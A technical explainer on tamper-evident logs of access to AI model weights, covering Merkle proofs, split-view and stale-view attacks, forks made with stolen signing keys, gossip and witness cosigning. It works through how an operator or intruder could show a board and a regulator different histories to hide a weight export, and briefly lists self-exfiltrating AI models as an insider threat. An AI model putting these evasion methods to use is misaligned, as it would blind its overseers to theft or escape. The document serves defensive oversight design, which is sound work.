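# Split-view attacks and witness cosigning for an AI developer's weight-access log

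## Background: how an append-only log is signed and checked

A weight-access log is an AI developer's record of each time a person or program reads, copies, moves or decrypts the weights of one of its models. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The US research organisation RAND judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the barrier to misuse is low once a malicious actor has them. A useful log entry would give the time, the account or program that made the request, the machine, the file, the action and the person who approved it. Weights are easier to track than a developer's research know-how because they are files. As RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of it away.

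Several parties outside the developer's security team have reason to rely on such a log. Company directors do because, under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a large developer gives oversight of its most serious risks to a board committee or an independent body. An auditing firm might want to test a claim such as "only thirty people have read these weights since March", and a regulator looking into a theft would want to reconstruct who did what. The Code also gives signatories five days to file a first report after learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, and the access log is the obvious place to start investigating.

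None of these parties can expect the developer to publish the log. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous outside verification of developers' security claims, accepts that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. A weight-access log is an extreme case because it shows which machines hold the weights and which employees can reach them. RAND notes that attempts to recruit or coerce insiders often begin with a search for people who have access and an exploitable weakness. An attacker could do much of that search by reading a published log.

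The developer also runs the log, mainly because the events happen inside its own storage systems, key servers and computing clusters. The overseers' evidence therefore comes from the company they oversee. The Code's definition of insider threats covers senior management as well as disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that copy themselves out. Someone senior enough to take the weights may also be able to have the log changed afterwards.

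### What developers have disclosed

There is little public information about how AI developers log access to model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists weight security, meaning measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights, as a common element. A commitment to weight security does not specify how a developer records authorised access or who could check the record.

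RAND's 2024 report, still the usual benchmark, sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each aimed at a stronger class of attacker. At SL2, the developer gathers all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, but the threat model excludes insiders. SL3 includes insiders and adds approval by more than one person for sensitive operations, continuous manual monitoring and automated anomaly detection. SL4 adds hardware protection for the monitoring logs and an alert system that runs over them. The overviews of SL3 to SL5 list no signature by an outside party on those logs. Hardware protection makes a log hard for an intruder to edit, but it is less effective against the company that owns and configures the hardware.

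Where developers stand on this scale is mostly guesswork. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, the level that deals with insiders. She added that nobody had stated this publicly, and that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

The EU Code is more specific. Signatories agree to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, raise an alert when anyone copies the weights to an unmanaged device, encrypt them in storage and transit, and review who may access them at least every six months. But the registry only lists copies, so a developer could maintain it fully without recording who had opened each one. The measures also don't include a log that reveals tampering or one that outsiders sign. According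 to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that even those companies may show compliance with the law in other ways.

No AI developer appears to have published, or described running, a weight-access log that outside witnesses sign. The nearest thing is a proposal in Hardwitness' *For AI safety institutes · AI offices · Notified bodies*, an undated pitch for a pilot project in which three out of five witnesses would vouch for records of a model in use. A public AI safety institute would hold at least one of the witness identities. The records would show what a deployed model did, but not who had accessed its weights. Some developers may well keep stronger logs than they disclose.

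### Where the design comes from

An append-only log of weight access can use tools built for other purposes. Ralph Merkle patented the hash tree in 1979, and Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach later developed a version of it, the history tree, for tamper-evident logging, in which any later change to an old entry can be detected. In 2011 intruders compromised DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, which is a company whose signed certificates let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. Fraudulent certificates followed, and the owner of an affected site had no dependable way to find out that one existed. Google engineers began work on a remedy that year. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes it as a system of public, append-only logs. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue, and a site's owner can search the logs for any that the owner never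 requested. Google's Chrome browser began to require logging for one class of certificates in 2015 and for all new ones in April 2018. The later specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), notes that the same mechanism could log any form of binary data, which would include records of access to model weights.

### Hashes, signatures and trees

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. Certificate Transparency uses SHA-256, whose output is 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that share a hash. Someone who keeps only a document's hash can therefore check later whether a copy matches the original.

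A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer gives out. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The signer cannot plausibly disown a signed statement later, unless someone stole the private key. If a log's operator signs two incompatible statements, anyone who obtains both has evidence that the operator did so.

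A Merkle tree condenses a list of entries into one hash. The operator hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry, however old, changes the root. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the operator splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length and treats each part in the same way. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three into two and one. The number of entries fixes the shape of the tree, so the operator cannot rearrange it. Before hashing, the operator puts the byte 0x00 in front of each entry and the byte 0x01 in front of each joined pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

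A checkpoint is the operator's signed statement of the log's size and root hash at one moment. The Certificate Transparency term is "signed tree head". A checkpoint is only a few lines of text, but it commits the operator to every entry so far and their order.

A log can be checked against its checkpoints with two kinds of proof, each a short list of hashes. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint only adds entries to an earlier one, with nothing removed, altered or reordered.

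### A log grows from six entries to seven

Suppose that on Monday evening a weight-access log holds six entries, numbered 0 to 5, and that a director stores that evening's checkpoint. On Tuesday an engineer's job decrypts a copy of the weights, and the operator adds entry 6. Write H(x, y) for the hash of x and y joined together, and give three hashes a name:

- k is the hash over entries 0 to 3
- i is the hash over entries 4 and 5
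- j is the hash of entry 6

```
Monday: six entries        Tuesday: seven entries

     H(k, i)                  H(k, H(i, j))
     /     \                   /         \
    k       i                 k        H(i, j)
  (0-3)   (4-5)             (0-3)      /     \
                                      i       j
                                    (4-5)    (6)
```

Monday's root is H(k, i) and Tuesday's is H(k, H(i, j)). The director has both signed checkpoints and wants to know whether the second continues the first. The operator sends the consistency proof, which consists of the hashes i, j and k, and the director's software makes two comparisons.

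1. It computes H(k, i) and compares the result with the root in Monday's checkpoint.
2. It computes H(i, j), then H(k, H(i, j)), and compares the result with the root in Tuesday's checkpoint.

If both match, Tuesday's log begins with Monday's six entries, unchanged and in the same order, followed by one new entry.

Suppose the operator rewrites entry 2 overnight to hide an unauthorised copy. The hash over entries 0 to 3 changes from k to k′, and Tuesday's root becomes H(k′, H(i, j)). The operator has to send the director one value for that part of the tree. Sending k′ makes the comparison with Monday's root fail, and sending k makes the comparison with Tuesday's root fail. To pass both, the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash, which a good hash function rules out in practice. Deleting entry 2 fails for the same reason.

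The director can now discard Monday's checkpoint and keep only Tuesday's. If Tuesday's log continues Monday's and Wednesday's continues Tuesday's, then Wednesday's also continues Monday's. A party that follows a log for years needs to store only the latest checkpoint it has verified.

An inclusion proof uses the same tree. Suppose an auditing firm has the full text of entry 6 and wants to confirm that the entry is in Tuesday's log. The operator supplies i and k. The firm hashes the entry to get j, computes H(i, j) and then H(k, H(i, j)), and compares the result with the signed root. Entry 3 is deeper in the tree, so the operator must supply three hashes: the hash of entry 2, the hash over entries 0 and 1, and H(i, j). In both cases, the firm doesn't see the text of any other entry.

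Consistency proofs reveal even less because they contain no entries. The technique therefore works for a private log, since an outsider with no right to read the entries can still check that the log only grows. However, an outsider could guess a short, predictable entry and confirm the guess by hashing it, unless the operator mixes a secret random value into each entry before hashing.

Proofs stay short as the log grows because each new level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the longest inclusion proof. An inclusion proof for a log of n entries has at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, and Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof has at most one more than that. Twenty million is between 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) and 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million), so an inclusion proof in a log with 20 million entries has at most 25 hashes.

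| Entries in the log | Longest inclusion proof | Upper bound for a consistency proof | That bound in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 hashes | 4 hashes | 128 |
| 1,000 | 10 hashes | 11 hashes | 352 |
| 1 million | 20 hashes | 21 hashes | 672 |
| 20 million | 25 hashes | 26 hashes | 832 |

At about 55,000 accesses a day, a log would gain twenty million entries in a year. If each entry took 500 bytes, which is only a guess at a realistic size, the whole log would come to 10 gigabytes. A consistency proof for it would still fit in less than one kilobyte, so the log's size is a poor reason not to check it.

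### Who does what

The operator runs the log and signs its checkpoints. On the web, the operator is usually a different organisation from the certificate authority whose certificates are logged. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) reports that very few certificate authorities ran their own logs, and that Chrome accepted logs from only six operators, including Google and Cloudflare. Chrome also required signed statements from at least two logs for each certificate, so a certificate authority needed help from two dishonest log operators to issue a fraudulent certificate in secret. An AI developer that logs access to its own weights could hide an access without outside help. This is the main way the web's experience makes a weight-access log look safer than it is, and it is a reason to set stricter requirements for the developer's log than browsers set for certificate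 logs.

A checker is any person or machine that relies on the log and verifies proofs from it. It may be a director running a small program on a laptop, or a key server that decrypts weights only after verifying a proof that the request is in the log. A checker does not need to read the whole log or interpret its entries.

Judging the entries is the work of a monitor, who reads them and looks for suspicious ones. A valid proof shows that an entry is in the log, but it takes a monitor to notice that the entry describes a copy made at three in the morning to a machine nobody recognises. In Certificate Transparency anyone can do this, because Laurie and colleagues forbade log operators to put any conditions on retrieving the data. A weight-access log will have far fewer monitors: the developer's own security staff, and perhaps an auditing firm bound to confidentiality. (Engineers sometimes use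 "auditor" for software that checks a log's proofs. For an AI developer the word is better kept for an outside firm or body engaged to examine the company.)

A witness is a party independent of the log's operator that signs a checkpoint only if the checkpoint extends the last one the witness signed. It checks this using checkpoints and consistency proofs, without reading any log entries. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines a similar role for a new generation of web certificates. Its "cosigner" is a service that signs views of a log to assert, among other things, that the log is operating correctly.

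Witnesses are needed because the proofs cannot prevent everything a dishonest operator might do. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) lists three things the operator of a verifiable log should be unable to do: rewrite old entries, prove the presence of an entry that is not there, and show different logs to different people. Consistency proofs prevent the first and inclusion proofs the second. Neither prevents the third as long as each checker talks only to the operator, who can keep a separate log for each checker and answer honestly from that log.

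## How an operator can show different histories to different checkers

In the earlier example, the log held six entries on Monday evening. Suppose that a director and a regulator each stored that evening's checkpoint, whose root is H(k, i). At 02:14 on Tuesday, someone exports a weight file to a machine outside the company's cluster. Management tells the board but does not want to tell the regulator, so the operator prepares two versions of entry 6: one with hash e that records the export, and one with hash r that records a routine read by an evaluation job in the same minute.

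```
Tree A (for the board)          Tree B (for the regulator)

   H(k, H(i, e))                   H(k, H(i, r))
    /         \                     /         \
   k        H(i, e)                k        H(i, r)
 (0-3)      /     \              (0-3)      /     \
           i       e                       i       r
         (4-5)  (export)                 (4-5)   (read)
```

The operator uses the same key to sign a checkpoint for each tree, and both checkpoints give the log's size as seven entries. Each overseer asks for a consistency proof from Monday's checkpoint and an inclusion proof for entry 6.

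| | Director (tree A) | Regulator (tree B) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 6 | export of a weight file, 02:14 | routine read, 02:14 |
| Root in Tuesday's checkpoint | H(k, H(i, e)) | H(k, H(i, r)) |
| Consistency proof | i, e, k | i, r, k |
| Monday's root, recomputed | H(k, i): matches | H(k, i): matches |
| Tuesday's root, recomputed | H(k, H(i, e)): matches | H(k, H(i, r)): matches |
| Inclusion proof for entry 6 | i, k: matches | i, k: matches |

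The two consistency proofs differ in one hash, and the inclusion proofs are identical. The IETF's standard for certificate logs has an example of a seven-entry tree with the same shape, and it gives the same lists of hashes for an honest log. The operator has not forged any proofs, because Tree B is a correctly built log that contains a false entry.

### Why the operator can never join the trees again

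On Wednesday the operator adds entry 7, a genuine event that it is willing to show everyone, with hash x. Tree A's root becomes H(k, H(i, H(e, x))) and tree B's becomes H(k, H(i, H(r, x))). To end the deception by moving the regulator onto tree A, the operator would need a consistency proof from the regulator's seven-entry checkpoint to tree A's eight-entry one. That proof consists of the hash of entry 6, then x, i and k. Sending r as the hash of entry 6 produces the regulator's old root correctly but not tree A's new root, and sending e does the reverse.

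The operator can't make the two trees match by adding the missing export to tree B later. If the operator made the export entry 7 in tree B and the routine read entry 7 in tree A, both trees would hold the same eight entries. But the order would still differ, and H(e, r) does not equal H(r, e).

The operator therefore has to run two logs for as long as both overseers keep checking. This takes almost no extra computing, but keeping both histories plausible takes work. If the company closes the account that made the export, the operator can record the real reason in tree A but must invent another for tree B. The operator must also send each new checkpoint to the right overseer.

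Li, Krohn and colleagues worked out this consequence in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* for a file system stored on a server that its users do not trust. In their example, the server hides one user's latest change from another. Each user's software refuses any history that leaves out that user's own last operation, so from then on the two users sign incompatible histories and are "forked". Neither can see a later operation by the other without detecting the attack, a guarantee the paper calls fork consistency.

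Users of that file system sign their own changes, so the server can hide a change but cannot invent one. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider a harder case, where one untrusted party both writes and signs the log. An AI developer is in that position, so it can leave the export out of tree B and also invent the routine read.

The operator can abandon tree B if the regulator loses its stored checkpoint, perhaps because someone replaced a laptop. It can then offer the regulator tree A's latest checkpoint as a fresh start. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for logs of the encryption keys that messaging apps use, warns that users who lose their stored state are less able to detect a fork, and that an attacker may be able to cause the loss. Overseers should therefore keep their checkpoints somewhere the developer cannot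 reach. A year of daily checkpoints would take only about 41 kilobytes, based on Meiklejohn and colleagues' figure of 112 bytes each.

Detection also depends on which checkpoints people compare. Monday's are identical, so comparing them reveals nothing. Tuesday's have the same size but different roots, which anyone comparing them can see immediately. If one overseer holds a seven-entry checkpoint and the other an eight-entry one, they need a consistency proof between the two, which the operator cannot produce. *tlog checkpoint*, the checkpoint format specification, forbids a log from signing two checkpoints if no consistency proof between them can exist. A dishonest operator will ignore that rule, but it makes clear that an honest one never has a reason to sign such a pair.

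### Why no overseer can find the fork alone

Meiklejohn and colleagues define a split-view attack as a game. The attacker plays the operator and wins if one checker has verified that an entry is in the log under one checkpoint, while another has accepted a checkpoint at least as large for a list without that entry. The size condition excludes the case in which the second checker just has an older checkpoint, from before the entry was added. In the example, the operator has won by Tuesday morning, because the director has verified the export against a seven-entry checkpoint and the regulator has accepted a seven-entry checkpoint for a list that does not contain the export.

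If each checker exchanges proofs only with the operator, the operator can always show them different histories undetected by keeping separate logs. From tree B, the regulator receives a signed checkpoint, an entry and a few hashes. An honest company whose only event that night was a routine read would have sent exactly the same data, so the regulator cannot distinguish the two companies by any calculation on it. A stronger hash function or hourly checks would not help. To detect the split, the regulator needs to learn about a checkpoint from someone other than the operator.

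Laurie and colleagues, who designed Certificate Transparency, wrote that each log had to be treated as a trusted third party because it could show inconsistent views to different clients. They left the remedy to other documents. With a weight-access log, checkers would have to trust the developer itself.

### An old view served as current

The operator can also hide the export without writing a false entry. On Tuesday evening it gives the regulator Monday's checkpoint again, as if nobody had accessed the weights since. A stale view like this is not strictly a split view, because the director's seven-entry log continues the regulator's six genuine entries.

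The logging project Sigsum (2021) described the same trick as a "slow-down" attack on monitors. Whenever a monitor asks for the latest checkpoint, the attacker returns the one the monitor already has, or occasionally the next one. The monitor gets stuck or falls further behind, while other checkers accept entries it hasn't seen.

A stale view is easier to end than a fork. The operator gives the regulator Tuesday's real checkpoint with an ordinary consistency proof, and the regulator is back on the same log as everyone else. Nobody can prove afterwards that the log misbehaved. But the regulator then sees the export, so the operator has only delayed its discovery. After a theft, that delay may be enough, since investigators who learn of a copied file three weeks late are much less likely to find it.

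Sigsum's contributors disagreed about whether serving an old checkpoint counts as a split-view attack. One argued that witnesses were there to prevent split views and that monitors were better placed to handle old checkpoints. Another replied that the two attacks do the same damage, because in both cases a party looking for bad entries fails to find one that others have accepted. The second argument is more persuasive for overseers of a weight-access log, because a regulator who misses a weight export is no better off if the log they saw was accurate but outdated.

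The obvious defence is to limit the age of checkpoints. The IETF draft has each application set a maximum age, and a user's software rejects any older answer. A regulator might refuse checkpoints more than a day old and require the operator to issue one every few hours even when there are no new entries, so that the regulator can tell a period without entries from a withheld update. The date still has to come from someone reliable, because an operator that dates its own checkpoints can sign Monday's root again with Tuesday's date. It would then have signed a six-entry checkpoint dated later than a seven-entry one, but only someone who held both would notice.

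A date from a witness is better evidence that a checkpoint is current. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, a witness's cosignature means that the checkpoint was the largest consistent one the witness had observed as of the stated time. But if the operator has also withheld newer checkpoints from the witness, the witness will put a recent date on an old checkpoint.

Li and colleagues suggested a different way to limit the delay, using a trusted machine called a "time stamp box" that updates one file every five seconds. If two users can both see its latest update, the operator could have shown them different histories for five seconds at most. The method works only because the box's signature also covers the history that the box has seen. If an outsider just posted a random number to the weight-access log each day, the operator could copy the number into both trees.

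### A fork made with a stolen key

A log can be forked even when the company is honest. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that a thief who has a log's signing key can show false logs to chosen targets without the legitimate operator's knowledge. Suppose the person who exports the weights at 02:14 is an intruder who has also copied the signing key. The intruder can leave the export in the developer's log and sign tree B for the regulator.

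The intruder must also control what the regulator receives, either by taking over the website that serves the log or by intercepting the regulator's connection. Syta and colleagues take interception seriously because an attacker who controls a victim's network access can block every honest source of information. An employee who administers both the signing key and the website could carry out the attack much more easily. In either case, the company's own checks pass because the company holds the true log.

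A conflicting pair of checkpoints therefore shows that the same key signed both, but not who was using it. An honest developer has its own reason to want overseers to compare their checkpoints, because it might otherwise never find out that someone else was signing in its name.

### Entries that nobody logged, or nobody noticed

If the operator leaves the export out of every tree, there is no split view. The director and the regulator hold the same entries under the same root, so comparing checkpoints will not reveal the omission. Certificate Transparency addresses part of this problem with receipts. The IETF standard requires a log that accepts a certificate to return a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. Anyone who holds a promise with no matching entry after that time has evidence against the log. A weight-access log could give similar receipts to the programs that request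 weights. An access that bypassed the logging system would produce no receipt, and cosignatures would not reveal it either.

An operator who can omit an entry has little reason to fork the log, but a fork becomes attractive when something else depends on the entry. Suppose the key server decrypts weights only after verifying an inclusion proof for the request. To export the weights, the operator must record the export in a tree that the key server will accept. It can give the key server tree A, which contains the export, and give the director and the regulator tree B, which omits it. The two overseers could then compare checkpoints every day and find nothing wrong. Any comparison must also include the checkpoints that the company's machines relied on, which is easy to forget when designing an arrangement around boards and regulators.

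*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a related attack on software update logs. The attacker gives the victim a version with a backdoor, then immediately releases a clean version to everyone else. Both versions are in the same log, but hardly anyone looks at the first. The equivalent for model weights would be an export with a bland description, surrounded by thousands of routine reads. All checkpoints would agree, so the export would be discovered only if a monitor read the entries and asked about it.

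### How a private log changes the odds

A weight-access log might have only five checkers, whereas a public log has many users, most of whom the operator does not know. The operator can prepare a separate history for each of five checkers far more easily than for millions of browsers, and no stranger will accidentally see a tree meant for one of them. The small number also makes a split view easier to detect, because five checkers could compare all their checkpoints in a single email thread.

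The operator also knows every checker by name. Because the entries are confidential, overseers have to log in, so the operator can choose which tree to show each one before it sends anything. The IETF draft lists anonymous contact with the log among the factors that determine how quickly users detect a fork, since an operator that cannot tell who is asking cannot be sure which version to serve. A weight-access log could recover some of this protection by offering checkpoints without a login, as they contain no entries. The tree size in each checkpoint would reveal how often people use the weights, but operators can obscure this by adding dummy entries, which the draft describes as a way to hide the number of users. Knowing the checkers' names also helps the defence, because a regulator can draw up a complete list of the parties who should hold the same root hash, which an ordinary web user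 cannot do.

Giving the overseer access through the developer's own portal makes a split-view attack easier and has no security benefit. In the worst arrangement, the portal stores the overseer's last checkpoint, runs the checks itself and displays a green tick. The overseer then has no independent record of what it saw before and has verified nothing. Running the checking software on the overseer's own machine solves that problem, but the operator can still send it tree B.

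Confidentiality also gives the operator an excuse for showing overseers different entries. A regulator may be entitled to see only the entries about one model while the board sees them all, so neither may be suspicious if their extracts differ. But redaction does not explain different roots, because an operator can withhold an entry's text and still supply its hash, and everyone's proofs will lead to the same root. Overseers should insist on a single shared log, because a company that keeps a separate log for each overseer can offer an innocent explanation for any mismatch.

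Emerging standards for logs of this kind do not necessarily prevent split views. IETF's *CLL* (2026), a draft for logs that an operator keeps itself, lets the operator decide whether to register checkpoints with an outside service. A developer could therefore follow such a standard fully and still be able to fork its log.

Finally, an AI developer's overseers seldom talk to one another. Directors owe the company confidentiality, and they may want a lawyer's advice before sending a regulator anything, even a root hash. Long periods can therefore pass in which nobody compares checkpoints. But because a fork is permanent, even rare comparisons will eventually expose it. A director and a regulator who compared their latest checkpoints once a year would still discover a fork that had hidden the theft of weights for eleven months, provided each had kept following the tree they were given.

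## Comparing checkpoints directly: gossip among checkers

An operator can keep two checkers on separate histories only while they never compare what it has sent them. Engineers call any exchange of checkpoints for this purpose gossip. The simplest version needs two checkers and three steps:

1. They send each other their latest checkpoints and verify the operator's signature on each.
2. If the sizes are equal, they compare the roots. If not, each asks the operator for a consistency proof from the smaller log to the larger one.
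3. They raise an alarm if the roots differ, if the proof fails, or if no proof arrives by an agreed deadline.

Suppose again that the director is on tree A, which records the 02:14 export, and the regulator is on tree B, which records a routine read. The result depends on which checkpoints they hold when they compare.

| Regulator's checkpoint | Director's checkpoint | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
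| Tree B, seven entries | Tree A, seven entries | H(k, H(i, r)) and H(k, H(i, e)) differ | Proof of a fork |
| Tree B, seven entries | Tree A, eight entries | The operator has no valid consistency proof to send | Alarm |
| Monday's, six entries | Tree A, seven entries | The operator sends i, e and k, and the proof passes | No alarm, but the regulator learns that a seventh entry exists |

Two different roots for the same size are conclusive evidence of a split view because the operator has signed both. A missing proof is weaker evidence, as Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*. The operator can blame an outage, and outsiders have only the two checkers' word that they asked for the proof. The paper proposes that everyone who hears of the alarm request the same proof from the log.

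The director and the regulator can often prove the fork without the operator's help. If the director has an inclusion proof for entry 6 in the eight-entry log, it consists of x, i and k. Combining i and k with the entry's own hash, e, gives tree A's root at seven entries, H(k, H(i, e)). The regulator holds a signed seven-entry checkpoint with a different root, so the two overseers can prove the fork. Keeping old checkpoints is simpler still, because the director can then compare Tuesday's checkpoint directly with the regulator's checkpoint of the same size.

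### Designs for the web

In Certificate Transparency, every browser is a potential checker, but browsers cannot contact one another. Chuat and colleagues used websites to relay checkpoints between them. A browser attaches its latest checkpoint to an ordinary encrypted request, the site replies with the one it holds, and later visitors receive whatever the site has collected. Each browser keeps only the largest checkpoint it has verified, which is enough to reveal any fork that an earlier one would have.

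The researchers simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with one user in a thousand taking part, or about 2.5 million people. When browsers and sites exchanged checkpoints without proofs, their extra requests to the log for consistency proofs came to 8.58% of all encrypted connections. Sending each checkpoint with a proof from an earlier one cut that to 0.0058%. About 70% of the browsers then held a checkpoint from the past day, compared with under 22% of browsers that didn't gossip and contacted the log only when they met a new certificate. The simulation measured how quickly checkpoints spread, which is only an indirect guide to how quickly anyone would notice a fork.

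*Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2015), an IETF draft, described three channels. "Pollination" uses websites as pools of checkpoints, much as Chuat and colleagues did. In "feedback", a browser returns a log's receipts (signed promises to add a certificate) to the website that supplied them, and the site passes them to services that check logs. In the "trusted auditor relationship", the browser deals with one checking service that it trusts. An IETF reviewer wrote in *AD Review* that feedback was a fairly good way to catch broken promises, and that pollination was roughly the right approach to ensuring that everyone saw the same history. The 2018 version by Nordberg and colleagues expired that July, and the IETF lists the draft as inactive.

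*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposes that routers copy any checkpoint that passes through them unencrypted. A separate machine later asks the log to prove that the copies are consistent. The log's operator cannot link that machine to a particular router, so it does not know which version of the log to present. The routers must also give no sign that they are copying anything. In a test on programmable network hardware, the researchers found no loss of speed even when every packet carried a checkpoint of normal length. This approach protects people who have installed nothing, but only if their browsers fetch checkpoints unencrypted. It cannot help someone whose whole connection the attacker controls.

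An auditing firm could apply the idea to a weight-access log that offers checkpoints without a login. The firm would fetch a checkpoint from a network address the developer does not recognise and compare it with the one it received under its own name.

### Why browsers did not adopt gossip

Dahlberg and colleagues found almost no gossip in use in 2018. In 2026, Treitz and Künnemann's *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* described the exchange of checkpoints as deprecated and never implemented. One exception, according to Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues in *Consistency-or-Die*, is Apple's iMessage, which relies on gossip to keep its log of encryption keys consistent. They consider the protection weak because users lack a good channel outside the service. They also cite reports from 2016, 2017 and 2020 of certificate logs that had produced split views.

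Privacy was one obstacle to gossip. A checkpoint is the same for everyone and reveals little, but a receipt belongs to one certificate, so sharing it shows which website somebody visited. Asking a log for an inclusion proof reveals the same thing to the log. Browsers also have no standard way to message each other, and home routers and firewalls make most of them hard to reach from outside. Passing messages through websites would have required changes to web servers, which their owners usually update by hand. The network version needed new router functions and unencrypted traffic at a time when engineers were trying to encrypt everything.

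These obstacles matter little for a weight-access log whose overseers know each other's names and telephone numbers. The overseers' difficulties are legal and organisational, such as a director's duty of confidentiality.

### Chrome's alternative: auditing a sample

Chrome checks a sample of receipts instead. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) explains that users of its Enhanced Safe Browsing setting have shared some of their receipts with Google since version 90. Google checks whether the logs contain the matching certificates. By 2023, browsers with default settings were taking part too. DeBlasio said in a reply in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* that these browsers select a small proportion of connections and look up a receipt "k-anonymously", meaning that the query fits many receipts.

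This catches forks as well as omissions. If a log shows a certificate to its victim and hides it from Google, the victim's receipt has no match in Google's copy of the log. But it works only if Chrome happens to pick that connection. Treitz and Künnemann give the odds. If Chrome audits each certificate with probability p, a single false certificate escapes with probability 1 − p. All n false certificates escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is

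1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Answering Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, Chris Thompson of the Chrome team said that an initial rate of one in 10,000 had worked well and had caught certificates missing from the logs. At that rate, the formula gives:

| False certificates sent to participating browsers | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
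| 46,050 | 99% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching mass surveillance but very poor at catching an attack on one person. Stealing model weights is more like an attack on one person, since one export may be enough. With n = 1, the chance of detection is p.

In a weight-access log, the key server could send every receipt to an overseer outside the company, whose software could check them all rather than a sample. At 55,000 accesses a day, inclusion proofs of at most 25 hashes each would total about 44 megabytes a day. If the key server accepted the export on the basis of tree A, its receipt would have no match in the regulator's tree B.

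### What a mismatch proves, and about whom

The overseers may find two conflicting roots. Treitz and Künnemann examined what follows from such a discovery using Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on a protocol or proves that there are none. Their model assumes perfect cryptography and an attacker who controls the network. Certificate authorities, logs and monitors can each become dishonest, alone or together. They tested whether, when a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence identifies everyone whose misconduct caused it and nobody else.

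| Design | Who must be honest to hold a certificate authority to account | Can an honest monitor catch a log that forks? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | Log and monitor | No |
| With gossip | Log and monitor | Yes |
| With auditing of receipts | Monitor | Yes |

The results for auditing apply only to certificates that Chrome audits. Tamarin found a simple attack that exposes a gap in gossip. A dishonest log gives a browser a certificate with a valid inclusion proof, but shows the monitor a history that omits the certificate. When the browser passes its checkpoint to the monitor, the log cannot prove that the two histories are consistent, and the monitor rightly blames the log. But because a checkpoint contains no certificates, the monitor cannot tell whether the log hid a forgery, for which a certificate authority would share the blame, or a harmless certificate. A log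 could even hide a harmless certificate to cast suspicion on an innocent authority. Auditing closes the gap because the browser hands over the certificate.

Overseers who compare a weight-access log's roots without seeing its entries are in the monitor's position. They cannot tell from a mismatch whether the hidden event was a theft, an embarrassing mistake or a routine job that a software fault recorded twice. The person who exported the weights may have had no part in the fork. A regulator should therefore treat a mismatch as proof of a broken log and grounds for an investigation, but not as proof that weights have left the company.

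The overseers can narrow down where their views of the log differ without reading any entries. In the example, their inclusion proofs for entry 6 both contain the hashes i and k, so entries 0 to 5 are identical and only entry 6 differs. Someone has to read both versions of entry 6 to learn what each records.

They should arrange for this before any dispute, because nobody can recover an entry's text from its hash and the developer might refuse to supply it or claim to have lost it. The auditing firm could receive each entry as the operator logs it and store it outside the company. If the operator mixes a secret random value into each entry before hashing, the firm also needs that value to prove that the text matches the signed root.

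### When the operator carries the messages

Gossip fails if the operator can alter it in transit. Suppose the director sends tree A's checkpoint to the regulator through a board portal that the company runs. The portal can replace it with tree B's, then replace tree B's with tree A's in the regulator's reply, so both overseers see a match. The signatures on the checkpoints don't prevent this, because the operator signed both.

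If the overseers added their own signatures, and each had the other's genuine public key, the portal could block a message but not change it. Messaging apps have a harder version of this problem because they have billions of users, most of whom can reach each other only through the company's server, which also hands out the keys.

Brorsson and colleagues proposed a lottery among the users. In each round, the server sends everyone its current signed view of the log. Each user's phone combines a shared random number with its own secret key to produce a lottery result that others can verify but nobody can predict. The few phones whose results fall below a set limit sign the view they received. The server learns which phones these are only after it has committed to a view, so it cannot single them out for a different one. Every phone then downloads the signatures and checks that at least a minimum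 number are for the same view it received. If the check fails, the phone permanently stops using the service.

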